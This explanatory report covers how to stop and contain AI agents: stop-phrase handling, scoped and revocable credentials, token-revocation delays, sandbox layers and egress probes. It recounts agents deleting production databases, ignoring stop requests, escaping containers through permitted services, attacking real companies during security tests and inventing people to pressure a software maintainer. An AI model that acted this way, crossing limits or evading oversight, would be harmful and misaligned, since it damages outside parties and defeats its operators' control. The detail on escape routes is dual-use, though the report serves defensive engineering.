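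The same typed word can be a stop request or an external stop, depending on whether the harness recognises it, and users can't easily tell which they have sent. OpenClaw now ends a run when the user types "stop", but "stop deleting my emails" isn't on its list of recognised stop phrases and would go to the model as guidance. A setting that is off by default makes every new message interrupt the current run. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to kill any processes it has left running in the background, so stopping those processes this way depends on the model's cooperation.

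### Telling the causes apart

When an agent keeps going after being asked to stop, the failure looks much the same from outside whatever the cause. Different causes need different fixes, and reviewers can often identify the cause from a log of what the model received and wrote.

| Cause | What the log would show | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness lost an earlier instruction | The rule is missing from the model's latest input | Repeat the run with the rule stored outside the conversation |
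| The message arrived late or went unnoticed | The stop is absent, or buried in a tool's output | Send the same words as a direct message between steps |
| Task persistence | The model acknowledges the stop and finishes anyway | Send the stop after the task is complete |
| Conflicting instructions | The model weighs the stop against another order | State in advance which instruction wins |
| Resistance | The model acts to prevent the shutdown itself | Remove the task and any conflict, then see whether it still does so |

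Yue's agent started deleting email because the harness had lost her instruction, and her later messages may have failed to stop it for a separate reason. Restoring the instruction would have prevented the deletions, but it wouldn't have helped the next time someone needed to stop the agent. Enforcing such rules in the tools is more durable than keeping them in the conversation. If the mail tool requires approval before it deletes anything, compaction can't erase that requirement.

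Task persistence is hard to separate from conflicting instructions, because an assigned task is itself an instruction. The DeepMind results suggest that settling priorities in advance removes much of what looks like persistence. Yet the OpenAI models in Munirathinam's test kept working after a direct message told them to issue no further commands and return control. The rule that stopping took priority over finishing the task wasn't in that message, only in a specification that the models probably never saw.

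A conflict can also be about who has the right to give orders. In a smaller login test, Munirathinam told agents that the server's owner had authorised their work, while a notice on the server denied them access. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the notice and withdrew both times. Either choice could be correct. Outsiders can easily disrupt an agent that obeys any text claiming authority, but an agent that follows only its original prompt may ignore a legitimate order to stop. The retailer can reduce the problem by sending stop orders through a separate channel that only authorised staff can use.

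A better request helps least when the cause is resistance, because the model has understood the request and is working against it. Resistance is also the cause with the least evidence from ordinary deployments. Yue's case and the maths experiments can both be explained without it.

### Asking first, with something behind the request

A stop request is useful mainly because it lets an agent finish tidily, which it can't do if its process is killed. Under Munirathinam's specification, a halted agent should complete only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state, then report what it has done and why it stopped. The clean-up agent could finish the merge it was halfway through and save its place.

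The engineer should decide beforehand how long to wait for the agent to stop. If the agent causes four side effects a minute, a 30-second grace period allows about two more. That is acceptable if it avoids a half-finished merge, but not if the agent is sending strangers' addresses to customers. She can then block the agent's tools first and then ask it to stop. The agent can still write a summary with its tools blocked, but she should check the summary against the database because the agent may be wrong about its own work.

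When the time runs out, the harness or the key service should end the run without asking the model whether it has finished, because an agent busy with one long command may not reply.

A request to stop adds little as a backup to an external stop. Suppose the external stop fails one time in ten, and agents obey requests 23% of the time, as they did in Munirathinam's simulated task. If the two failures are independent, using both lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 7.7%. In the earlier retailer example, testing the external stop monthly instead of yearly lowered the chance of failure from 10% to 0.8%. A request would help even less with an agent that actively resists, because the two failures would coincide.

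The word people are most likely to type should therefore trigger the external stop directly. OpenClaw has a list of phrases that do this in several languages, but no list can cover everything a frightened user might write. A large stop button on the phone, connected to the harness rather than the conversation, would have let Yue stop the agent without running to her computer.

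## Credentials that can be narrowed and withdrawn

A stop button that works through the harness depends on the harness working, but revoking a credential does not. Revoking the retailer's database key stopped the merging whichever copy of the harness was running, because the database refused every later call. The key also limited the damage the agent could do before then, since an agent that can open only customer records can't delete the payroll. But revocation took effect immediately only because that database checked the key on every call, which many services don't do.

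### An identity of its own

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use somebody's login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members of the foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, report that private equity firms run assistants on partners' logins and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The agent's actions then appear in the logs as the person's, and locking out the agent also locks out the person.

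The foundation wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it works for. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an established standard for this, lets a program prove what it is without storing a password. In SPIRE, software that implements the standard, a small service on each machine inspects any process that requests an identity. It might check which user account the process runs under and which software image it came from. If these details match an entry an administrator has registered, the process receives a signed document with its name and an expiry time, typically an hour or less away. SPIRE keeps replacing the document before it expires, until an administrator deletes the entry.

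### Exchanging the identity for a narrower token

The identity document proves which program is calling, but it shouldn't open anything by itself. The agent exchanges it for an *access token*, a temporary credential that a particular service accepts. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program act on somebody's behalf, has an extension for this called token exchange. For the retailer's clean-up it would work like this:

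1. The harness sends two credentials to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. One represents the data manager who ordered the clean-up, and the other is the agent's identity document.
2. It asks for a token for the customer database, with permission to merge and delete customer records.
3. The server checks whether this agent may do this for this manager. It can refuse or grant less.
4. It returns a signed token that names the manager, the agent acting for her, the database, the permissions and the expiry time.
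5. The database checks the signature and these details on each call. A different service would reject the token because it names the database.

The clean-up agent gets a separate token for sending email. If it delegates address checks to a second agent, another exchange can produce a token that only allows reading addresses. The permissions should shrink at each step, but the exchange standard doesn't ensure this, so the server's rules have to. The standard also doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so revoking the clean-up agent's token may leave the second agent's token working.

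Ordinary OAuth permissions are also coarse. A permission to change customer records can't be limited to merging records whose email addresses match. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows more detailed permissions. The database would still have to enforce them. The OpenID Foundation notes that current standards don't settle whose permissions apply when an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different access rights.

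Official guidance for agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the advance listing for Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of those comments but not yet a project description. (The centre now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the proposal had "AI".) The OpenID Foundation considers existing frameworks adequate for agents inside a single organisation (*OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*). It considers authority that passes through networks of agents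 a harder problem, and is developing an extension for that. The retailer therefore has no reason to wait for further guidance, as long as its agents work only on its own systems.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

A model can repeat anything it reads. If a token appears in its prompt, or in a file that its scripts can open, the token may end up in a log or an email. A *broker* prevents this by holding the tokens so that the agent never has them. When the agent sends a request, such as deleting record 4417, the broker checks the agent's identity, attaches the right token, forwards the call and returns only the result. The vault and proxy in Anthropic's hosted service act as a broker.

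Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's proposal, suggests a stricter arrangement for coding agents, with three separate containers. The agent runs in an untrusted container, the broker runs in a second, and a third has the privileges to carry out approved actions.

A broker also lets the engineer cut off the clean-up agent's access quickly. If the broker stops attaching the agent's tokens, the agent loses access at its next call, even if the tokens remain valid for another hour. This works only if network limits keep the agent from reaching the database by another route. The broker doesn't stop bad requests that fall within the agent's permissions, and if it breaks down, every agent that uses it loses access.

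Companies sometimes need a broker just to reach the model. The OpenID Foundation reported that, as of March 2026, most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required *API keys* for direct access. These are fixed strings that work for anyone who has them, usually until someone cancels them.

### Three databases and the scope that was missing

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose customers are car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The founder of PocketOS, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed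 in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody could have revoked the token in nine seconds, so only its scope could have limited the damage. Gizmochina, a technology news site, reports that the token was created for a limited job, such as managing web domains, but had full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice of scope obvious, but maintains that the right scope existed. That is only partly convincing. Railway could limit a token to one project and one environment, so a token for staging could not have touched the live volume. But if the token was meant to manage the live system's domains, it needed access to the live environment and would also have needed a limit on actions, such as "change domains, delete nothing". Abdelwahab describes permissions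 this specific only for outside apps that log in through OAuth.

Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company also now waits 48 hours before making deletions requested by programs permanent, as it already did for people using the dashboard.

A less well-documented case appeared in July. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), on the website of the security company Secure.com, relays one developer's account of connecting a coding agent to a live database with broad access. The developer told the agent to run whatever commands it needed to fix problems with the database's structure and content. Ten minutes later every table was empty. A read-only credential would have prevented the loss, but the agent couldn't have made the repairs. A credential for a copy of the database would have let the agent do the work and the developer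 inspect the result before changing the live data.

The same scope would have helped in July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live records belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

In all three cases the agent did something its task didn't require, and scoping prevents that kind of harm well. The retailer's agent, however, merged families while doing its job of merging records, so any token that let it do that job would also have let it merge the wrong people. A cap on the number of merges per token would have limited the damage. Without a cap, the engineer has to withdraw the token quickly.

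### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

Access tokens are often *self-contained*. They carry their permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature, which a service can verify without contacting the issuer. This is fast, and it works even when the issuer is down. But a service that doesn't contact the issuer will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Suppose the clean-up agent uses self-contained tokens for both the database and the mail tool, and each lasts 60 minutes. The agent receives a new pair at 2:05 and the engineer revokes them at 2:10. The issuer refuses to renew them, but both services accept them until 3:05. At four side effects a minute, the agent can cause another 220 after the engineer believes she has stopped it. If she revokes a token at a random point in its life, the revocation takes effect 30 minutes later on average, which is also how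 long she spent deciding.

In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, ordinary access tokens can remain valid for up to 90 minutes after an administrator's revocation, according to the security company ERNW's analysis in Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft, recommends that tokens in US federal systems generally last no more than one hour. The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, though its members have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months.

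A shorter token lifetime shortens the delay, and a check with the issuer on every call removes it. Both put more load on the issuer and make agents more dependent on it. The table is for a hypothetical company with 1,000 agents. Each agent makes two calls a second, renews its tokens only when they expire, and stops if the issuer doesn't answer.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token | Check on every call |
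|---|---|---|---|
| Access after revocation | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | None for new calls |
| Further side effects, at four a minute | Up to 240 | Up to 20 | Only those already under way |
| Requests to the issuer | 0.3 a second | 3.3 a second | 2,000 a second |
| Effect of a 10-minute issuer outage | One agent in six loses access | All lose access within 5 minutes | All lose access at once |

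For the retailer, the 5-minute token looks like the best choice. It causes twelve times as many requests as the 60-minute token, but still very few, and the remaining delay is short compared with the engineer's half hour. The best lifetime depends on the agent's speed. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) reports a calculation by Michał Piszczek, who has written about revocation, that an agent performing 100 actions a second can perform 90,000 during the life of a 15-minute token. With a 5-minute token, it could still perform 30,000.

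A company can also set different checks for different calls. For instance, the agent could look up records with an ordinary token, while every deletion would require a check with the issuer. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Alternatively, each service can download a signed list of revoked tokens at regular intervals and check calls against its own copy. Legant, software for issuing and checking tokens, offers this option as well as a check on every call. If 20 services each fetch the list every 30 seconds, the issuer receives less than one request a second, however many calls the agents make. Revocation then takes about half a minute, plus up to five seconds because Legant's server may hand out a slightly old list.

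### Sending the revocation to the services

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, but they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. It also judged that checking every call would take too many resources. Its alternative, continuous access evaluation, has the token issuer notify services when something important changes. For example, when an administrator revokes a user's access, Entra ID, the issuer, sends an event to participating services. At the next call, a service finds the event, rejects the unexpired token, and tells the calling program to request a new one. Entra ID then reconsiders whether to issue it. The messages follow a profile that the OpenID Foundation publishes, so other companies can build the same kind of system.

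Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay by repeating a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, a common interface to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination, so these figures show only the rough size of the delay.

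Limited support for the mechanism is a bigger problem than its speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported it. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Storage or in Azure Key Vault, which holds other secrets. Even when a service supports the mechanism, the calling program must request a token that uses it, and some of Microsoft's own programs don't. A drill with one program is therefore weak evidence of what will happen with another program that calls the same service.

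Agents with their own identities get less protection than people do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, continuous access evaluation covers software only when it calls Microsoft Graph. It excludes managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for the software it hosts. Where the feature applies, it is a considerable improvement on waiting for a token to expire, which usually takes 60 or 90 minutes according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

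Because services can reject these tokens early, Microsoft allows some of them to last up to 28 hours. The long lifetime is a drawback when the relevant event isn't on the list of those that trigger early rejection. The list includes disabling an account but not removing a role, and Microsoft says that changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect. An engineer who tries to narrow an agent's access during an incident may have to wait far longer than one who disables the agent altogether.

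The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has a draft that addresses a different part of the problem, finding all the tokens. In *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a single request starts, but does not complete, the revocation of every token that belongs to one user or program. Lane notes that under the existing standard for revoking one token, the issuer returns the same success message even for a token that never existed. He also passes on Piszczek's advice to decide in advance what "revoke this agent" includes, since the agent may have created new keys or added an administrator during a run.

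### Keys that several agents share

Suppose the faulty clean-up agent and the returns department's agent use the same database key. The engineer can't revoke it for only one of them, which was also true of the credential that OpenAI's research workloads shared until July. She could issue a new key for returns and then revoke the old one, but the clean-up agent would keep merging in the meantime. And if both agents read their key from the same configuration file, the clean-up agent will pick up the new key too.

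Giving each kind of agent its own identity solves only part of this problem. If ten copies of the clean-up agent run under one name, the engineer still can't stop only the faulty one. The OpenID Foundation's group distinguishes between the identity of an agent's code, the identity of a running copy, and the instructions that copy works under. To stop either one run or the whole group, the retailer needs a name for each, and tokens that carry both names. The database can then refuse run 31, or every clean-up run, without affecting returns.

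API keys make withdrawal harder because people copy them. One key may sit in the configuration of several agents, a colleague's script and an old backup, and staff often discover who was using it only after they revoke it. That makes them slower to revoke it in an emergency.

### Credentials the agent finds for itself

PocketOS never meant to give its agent the token it used to delete the database. On 10 July, one of the agents in OpenAI's tests found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Disabling an agent's own identity has no effect on credentials like these. Only the organisation that issued them, or sometimes the person they belong to, can cancel them, and both may be unaware that an agent has them.

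Expiry helps here more than anywhere else. The token at PocketOS was long-lived and stored on the user's own machine. If it had lasted five minutes, it would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. Railway now lets people connect an agent by logging in through a browser and choosing which projects it may reach, which leaves no token on disk. But a new interface does not remove old keys from people's computers, and the agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer interfaces because it had found a key to a less protected one. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the new connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

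A service can also bind a token to a second secret. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the calling program signs each request with a private key, so a token copied from a log is useless without that key. But Lane points out that, according to the standard, the protection fails if hostile code runs inside the legitimate program, because that code can have the program sign its requests. An agent on a developer's own computer may be able to do the same. Binding works better when the key stays with a broker outside the sandbox.

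The retailer can search the agent's machine for stored keys before the first run and delete or replace any it finds. After an incident, staff should assume the agent might still use any secret it could have read. For OpenAI in July, that meant at least the 956 secrets its agents had read.

### A product that blocks credentials

Software companies have started to sell this kind of control. Axios describes "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to the company, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

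The range of levels is useful because it would let the retailer stop one session without stopping returns. The claim about evasion comes from the vendor, and Axios reports no test of it. Whether the claim is true depends on which credentials the product controls. If every call passes through MuleSoft's software, a block there could work at once, as with any broker. If the agent has found a database password in an old file, or already has a self-contained token that the database accepts directly, the product would need some way to make the database refuse that credential.

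TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends shutdown drills to confirm that credentials are revoked and that the agent can't get around the stop. A buyer could include both difficult cases in such a drill by leaving a test password where the agent's scripts can read it and giving the agent a 60-minute token just before the kill order. After the order, the buyer could try the password and the token directly on the database to see whether either still works.

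## Sandboxes and outgoing network access

Sandboxes and network rules limit what an agent can reach, whatever credentials it picks up. An agent that finds a database password in an old file can't use it if it can't reach the database. These limits also make the agent easier to stop. If everything the agent has started is inside one sandbox, an engineer can end all of it by shutting the sandbox down. To stop a program that the agent is running on somebody else's computer, the engineer has to find out that the program exists and then get its host to remove it. For instance, ending July's attack on Hugging Face took help from Modal, where OpenAI's agents were using a customer's sandbox.

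### Four layers and their assumptions

When the retailer's clean-up agent writes a script to compare addresses, the operating system can hide most files from the script, cap its memory and refuse some of its requests to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A *container* also gives the script its own view of the machine's files, programs and network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. The last layer, a firewall or gateway outside the sandbox, controls where network traffic may go.

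| Layer | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Files, memory and requests to the kernel | Staff set the permissions correctly and the kernel enforces them |
| Container | The script's view of the rest of the machine | The shared kernel has no flaw the agent can use |
| Virtual machine | Access to the physical machine underneath | The hypervisor has no such flaw, and nobody has given the virtual machine keys or folders from outside |
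| Network policy outside the sandbox | Where traffic can go | All traffic passes through it, the agent can't edit it, and no permitted service relays requests |

On 9 July, during OpenAI's incident, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls did not depend on that machine, so they still blocked the second agent from connecting directly to the internet. It needed the package service Artifactory to get out. Ten days later, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine underneath. A container that nobody has changed can therefore become unsafe overnight when someone publishes a flaw. OpenAI's responders then required a small virtual machine for every workload in that environment.

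### An outgoing request, step by step

Suppose the agent's script needs to check a postcode on a postal service's website. The retailer uses a *default-deny* policy, which blocks connections to any destination that isn't on an approved list.

1. The script sends its request to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. If the script tries to contact the postal service directly, the firewall drops the traffic.
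2. The proxy identifies the run that sent the request and looks up the approved list for that run.
3. It compares the request with the list, which might allow the clean-up to look up postcodes but not to upload files.
4. If the request matches, the proxy opens its own connection to the postal service and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses.
5. It logs the decision and returns the reply or the refusal to the script.

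The third step depends on how much of the traffic the proxy can read. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only passes it along can usually read the name of the site but not what the script does there. To tell a download from an upload, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which takes more work to set up. This matters most on sites where anyone can post. If the retailer approves a code-sharing site by name alone, it approves every account on the site, for publishing as well as downloading.

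During an incident, the engineer can isolate the run by emptying its approved list. She should also close connections that are already open, because many firewalls check their rules only when a connection begins. But an approved list, like a scoped token, would not have kept the families' records apart, because the agent needs both the database and the mail tool for its job.

### When a permitted service has wider access

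Like Artifactory, WebCache was a permitted service that gave OpenAI's agents a way out of their sandboxes. It provided some workloads with controlled access to web pages. On 26 May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, so it let them change outside sites as well as read them.

The real boundary of a sandbox includes everything its permitted services can reach on its behalf, and everything those services' suppliers can reach in turn. Suppose the retailer's approved list has four entries: the database, the mail tool, the postal service and a package mirror. The mail tool can send a message to anyone, and the mirror can download from public registries. Some databases can import files from web addresses, and if this one can, it is another way out. The four entries may therefore give the agent access to much of the internet.

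For each entry, the retailer needs to know whether the agent can influence where the service connects, and whether the service stores anything that other agents can read, as Artifactory did with the message board.

The simplest fix is often to reduce the service's own access. The retailer can load the packages it needs onto the mirror and then disconnect the mirror from the internet. It can also restrict the mail tool to one message template and to the address in the customer's record.

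### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's responders blocked access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed it from that research environment. They also deleted private links to WebCache and stopped workloads from creating internet-facing load balancers, which pass outside traffic to internal servers. Agents had created some of these load balancers the day before.

The design OpenAI is now introducing assumes that an agent may already control a workload, a supporting service or a whole machine. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct internet access or *transitive* access (access through another service). The one exception is a service that supplies cached web content for particular jobs. Other research workloads may also use that service, even to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

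Two separate layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines that runs it. Further controls are meant to prevent workloads, and any service an agent has taken over, from changing their own network limits or opening a new route out. This applies the tampering condition in the Singapore definition of interruptibility to the network, because an agent that can edit its own firewall rules can undo an engineer's decision to isolate it.

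A second layer helps when somebody misconfigures the first, as long as their exceptions don't come from the same list. It would not have prevented July's attack by itself, because the sandboxes were supposed to use Artifactory and both layers would have allowed that traffic. The ban on transitive access addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI's technical report presents the new design as work in progress and has no test results for it.

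### Anthropic's four incidents

In Anthropic's case, someone had left outgoing network access open. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and stopped them all that day after finding runs in which its model Claude might have had internet access. By 24 July it had searched 141,006 runs and identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

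An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open without either knowing.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Its first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

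| Model and number of runs | How the model came to attack a real target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, one run | Its fictional target became unreachable | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional company shared a name with a real website | Copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the site stopped responding |
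| Mythos 5, one run | It published a malicious software package meant for the fictional company | Got the package onto 15 outside systems and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model, one run | The test shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into outside systems and cloud accounts | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for roughly seven months. The earliest of the others happened in April and went unnoticed for about three. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, ample time to step in if anyone had been watching.

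In January, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It recognised that it could no longer finish and used a command to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach its target and broke into the outsider's machine. If the command had worked, it would probably have prevented the incident even with the network open.

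Anthropic later tested this idea by rerunning the internal research model from the moment its target disappeared, but with instructions that let it end a task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns in every rerun.

### From a network fault to a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the systems they attacked were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and acted recklessly by continuing the task when that could cause harm. It also regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

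The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real only three times. Anthropic also reran the model from the point just before it committed to publishing its package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the connection led to the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

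By contrast, Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed this was allowed, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic added a notice to the site forbidding access, the share of reruns in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%. A forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Such instructions can lose their effect quickly. When a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

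These reruns used edited transcripts, and other AI models classified most of the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. The network fault is no less important after the September findings. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, since a model's beliefs about the internet matter little if the model can't reach it. The findings do give less reason to expect that a model will notice an open boundary and stay inside it anyway.

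Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had mostly relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but the drive did not cover evaluations, especially those hosted by other companies. Anthropic now requires both its own staff and outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access unless a test needs it. Before every evaluation, staff must verify this and check that the task can be solved. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false. Anthropic has also built a classifier for its internal tests that blocks attempts to get out of the test environment,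 ends the task and alerts a person.

While reviewing its recent internal tests, the company found more sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of. None led to a break-in outside.

### The same test at other companies

Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's confirmation that an Irregular misconfiguration gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. An OpenAI model broke into a real website in the same way. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Google's confirmation in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google says Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and does not consider the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic initially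 reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the incidents to one scenario. Staff had checked that the name of the scenario's fictional company was unused, but missed a little-known real domain that used it. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Its monitoring tools had difficulty picking them out because the tests required attacks.

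### When the access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

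In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

None of the agents tried to break out of their sandbox, and they had no need to. In a post on outside tests, OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had the information they needed, so those errors can't fully explain the misbehavior.

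AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But this couldn't remove what the agents had left on GitHub, which hosts the software project. One agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, compared with fewer than 0.01% of Irregular's. The tasks, models and ways of counting differ too much to attribute the gap to internet access alone. Still, the gap suggests that a low rate in one test may not hold in another. AISI already set finer limits on network access in its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

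### Testing the boundary from inside

In all seven of Anthropic's runs, the prompt said there was no internet access, and the people responsible believed this. A small program inside the sandbox could have revealed the mistake by trying to open a connection.

Such a probe is much more efficient than waiting for a model to misbehave. At Irregular's rate of less than one incident in 10,000 simulations, a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have less than a one in ten chance of finding one. A probe can find an open connection on the first attempt, even if no model ever uses it.

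The retailer could set up a web server outside its network to receive test connections. Before each clean-up, a probe in the sandbox tries to reach that server, first directly and then through each permitted service. The probe also contacts one approved destination, which it should be able to reach. If it can't, the probe may be broken, and its failure to reach the outside server doesn't show that the sandbox is blocking connections. Staff check the outside server's log for connections, and the harness starts the agent only if there are none.

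The probe should keep running during the job, because somebody may add a temporary exception or a restarted sandbox may load old rules. If the probe runs every five minutes and the harness ends the job as soon as a forbidden connection succeeds, an opening on a route it tests can last about five minutes at most. With only a check at the start, the same opening could last for the rest of the job. Irregular also plans to recheck its scenarios before each run, partly because somebody can register a fictional company's name as a real website at any time.

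Testers also need to probe from every machine on which the agent could run code. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model reached the internet through other machines in the exercise, so a probe in the model's own container might have found nothing wrong.

Fixed probes check only the routes that somebody has thought of. On 8 July, a direct connection test from one of OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have been blocked, as intended, even while agents were getting out through Artifactory. Anthropic looks for unfamiliar routes by asking outside testers to have the model under test study the sandbox's configuration and then try to get out. During the test, people supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI is adding automated probes and decoys that raise an alert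 when an agent accesses them.

A model's failure to find a way out is weaker evidence than a success, because one supervised attempt may miss a route that one of tens of thousands of agents later finds. The retailer can use these searches to find new routes, close them, and add each one to the fixed probe to make sure it stays closed.

This testing is also for companies that don't run cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing its sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are higher than a business should expect because the tasks were impossible, but a business can easily set an impossible task by accident.

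### The cost to useful work

Isolation can make security tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate a model's abilities. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI developers and security firms were still debating the question in August. The argument for access is weaker when agents only need to download tools. AISI opened access for that purpose, but a mirror stocked with common tools would probably have met much of the need.

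This setup is a small burden for the retailer. Virtual machines use more memory than containers, and somebody has to maintain the approved list, but the clean-up uses the same four services every night. An agent that researches suppliers across the web is harder to confine because nobody can list its destinations in advance. The retailer could run it in a separate sandbox with no access to customer records or company keys. Misleading web pages could still affect its findings, but the agent would have little to leak and no internal system to damage.

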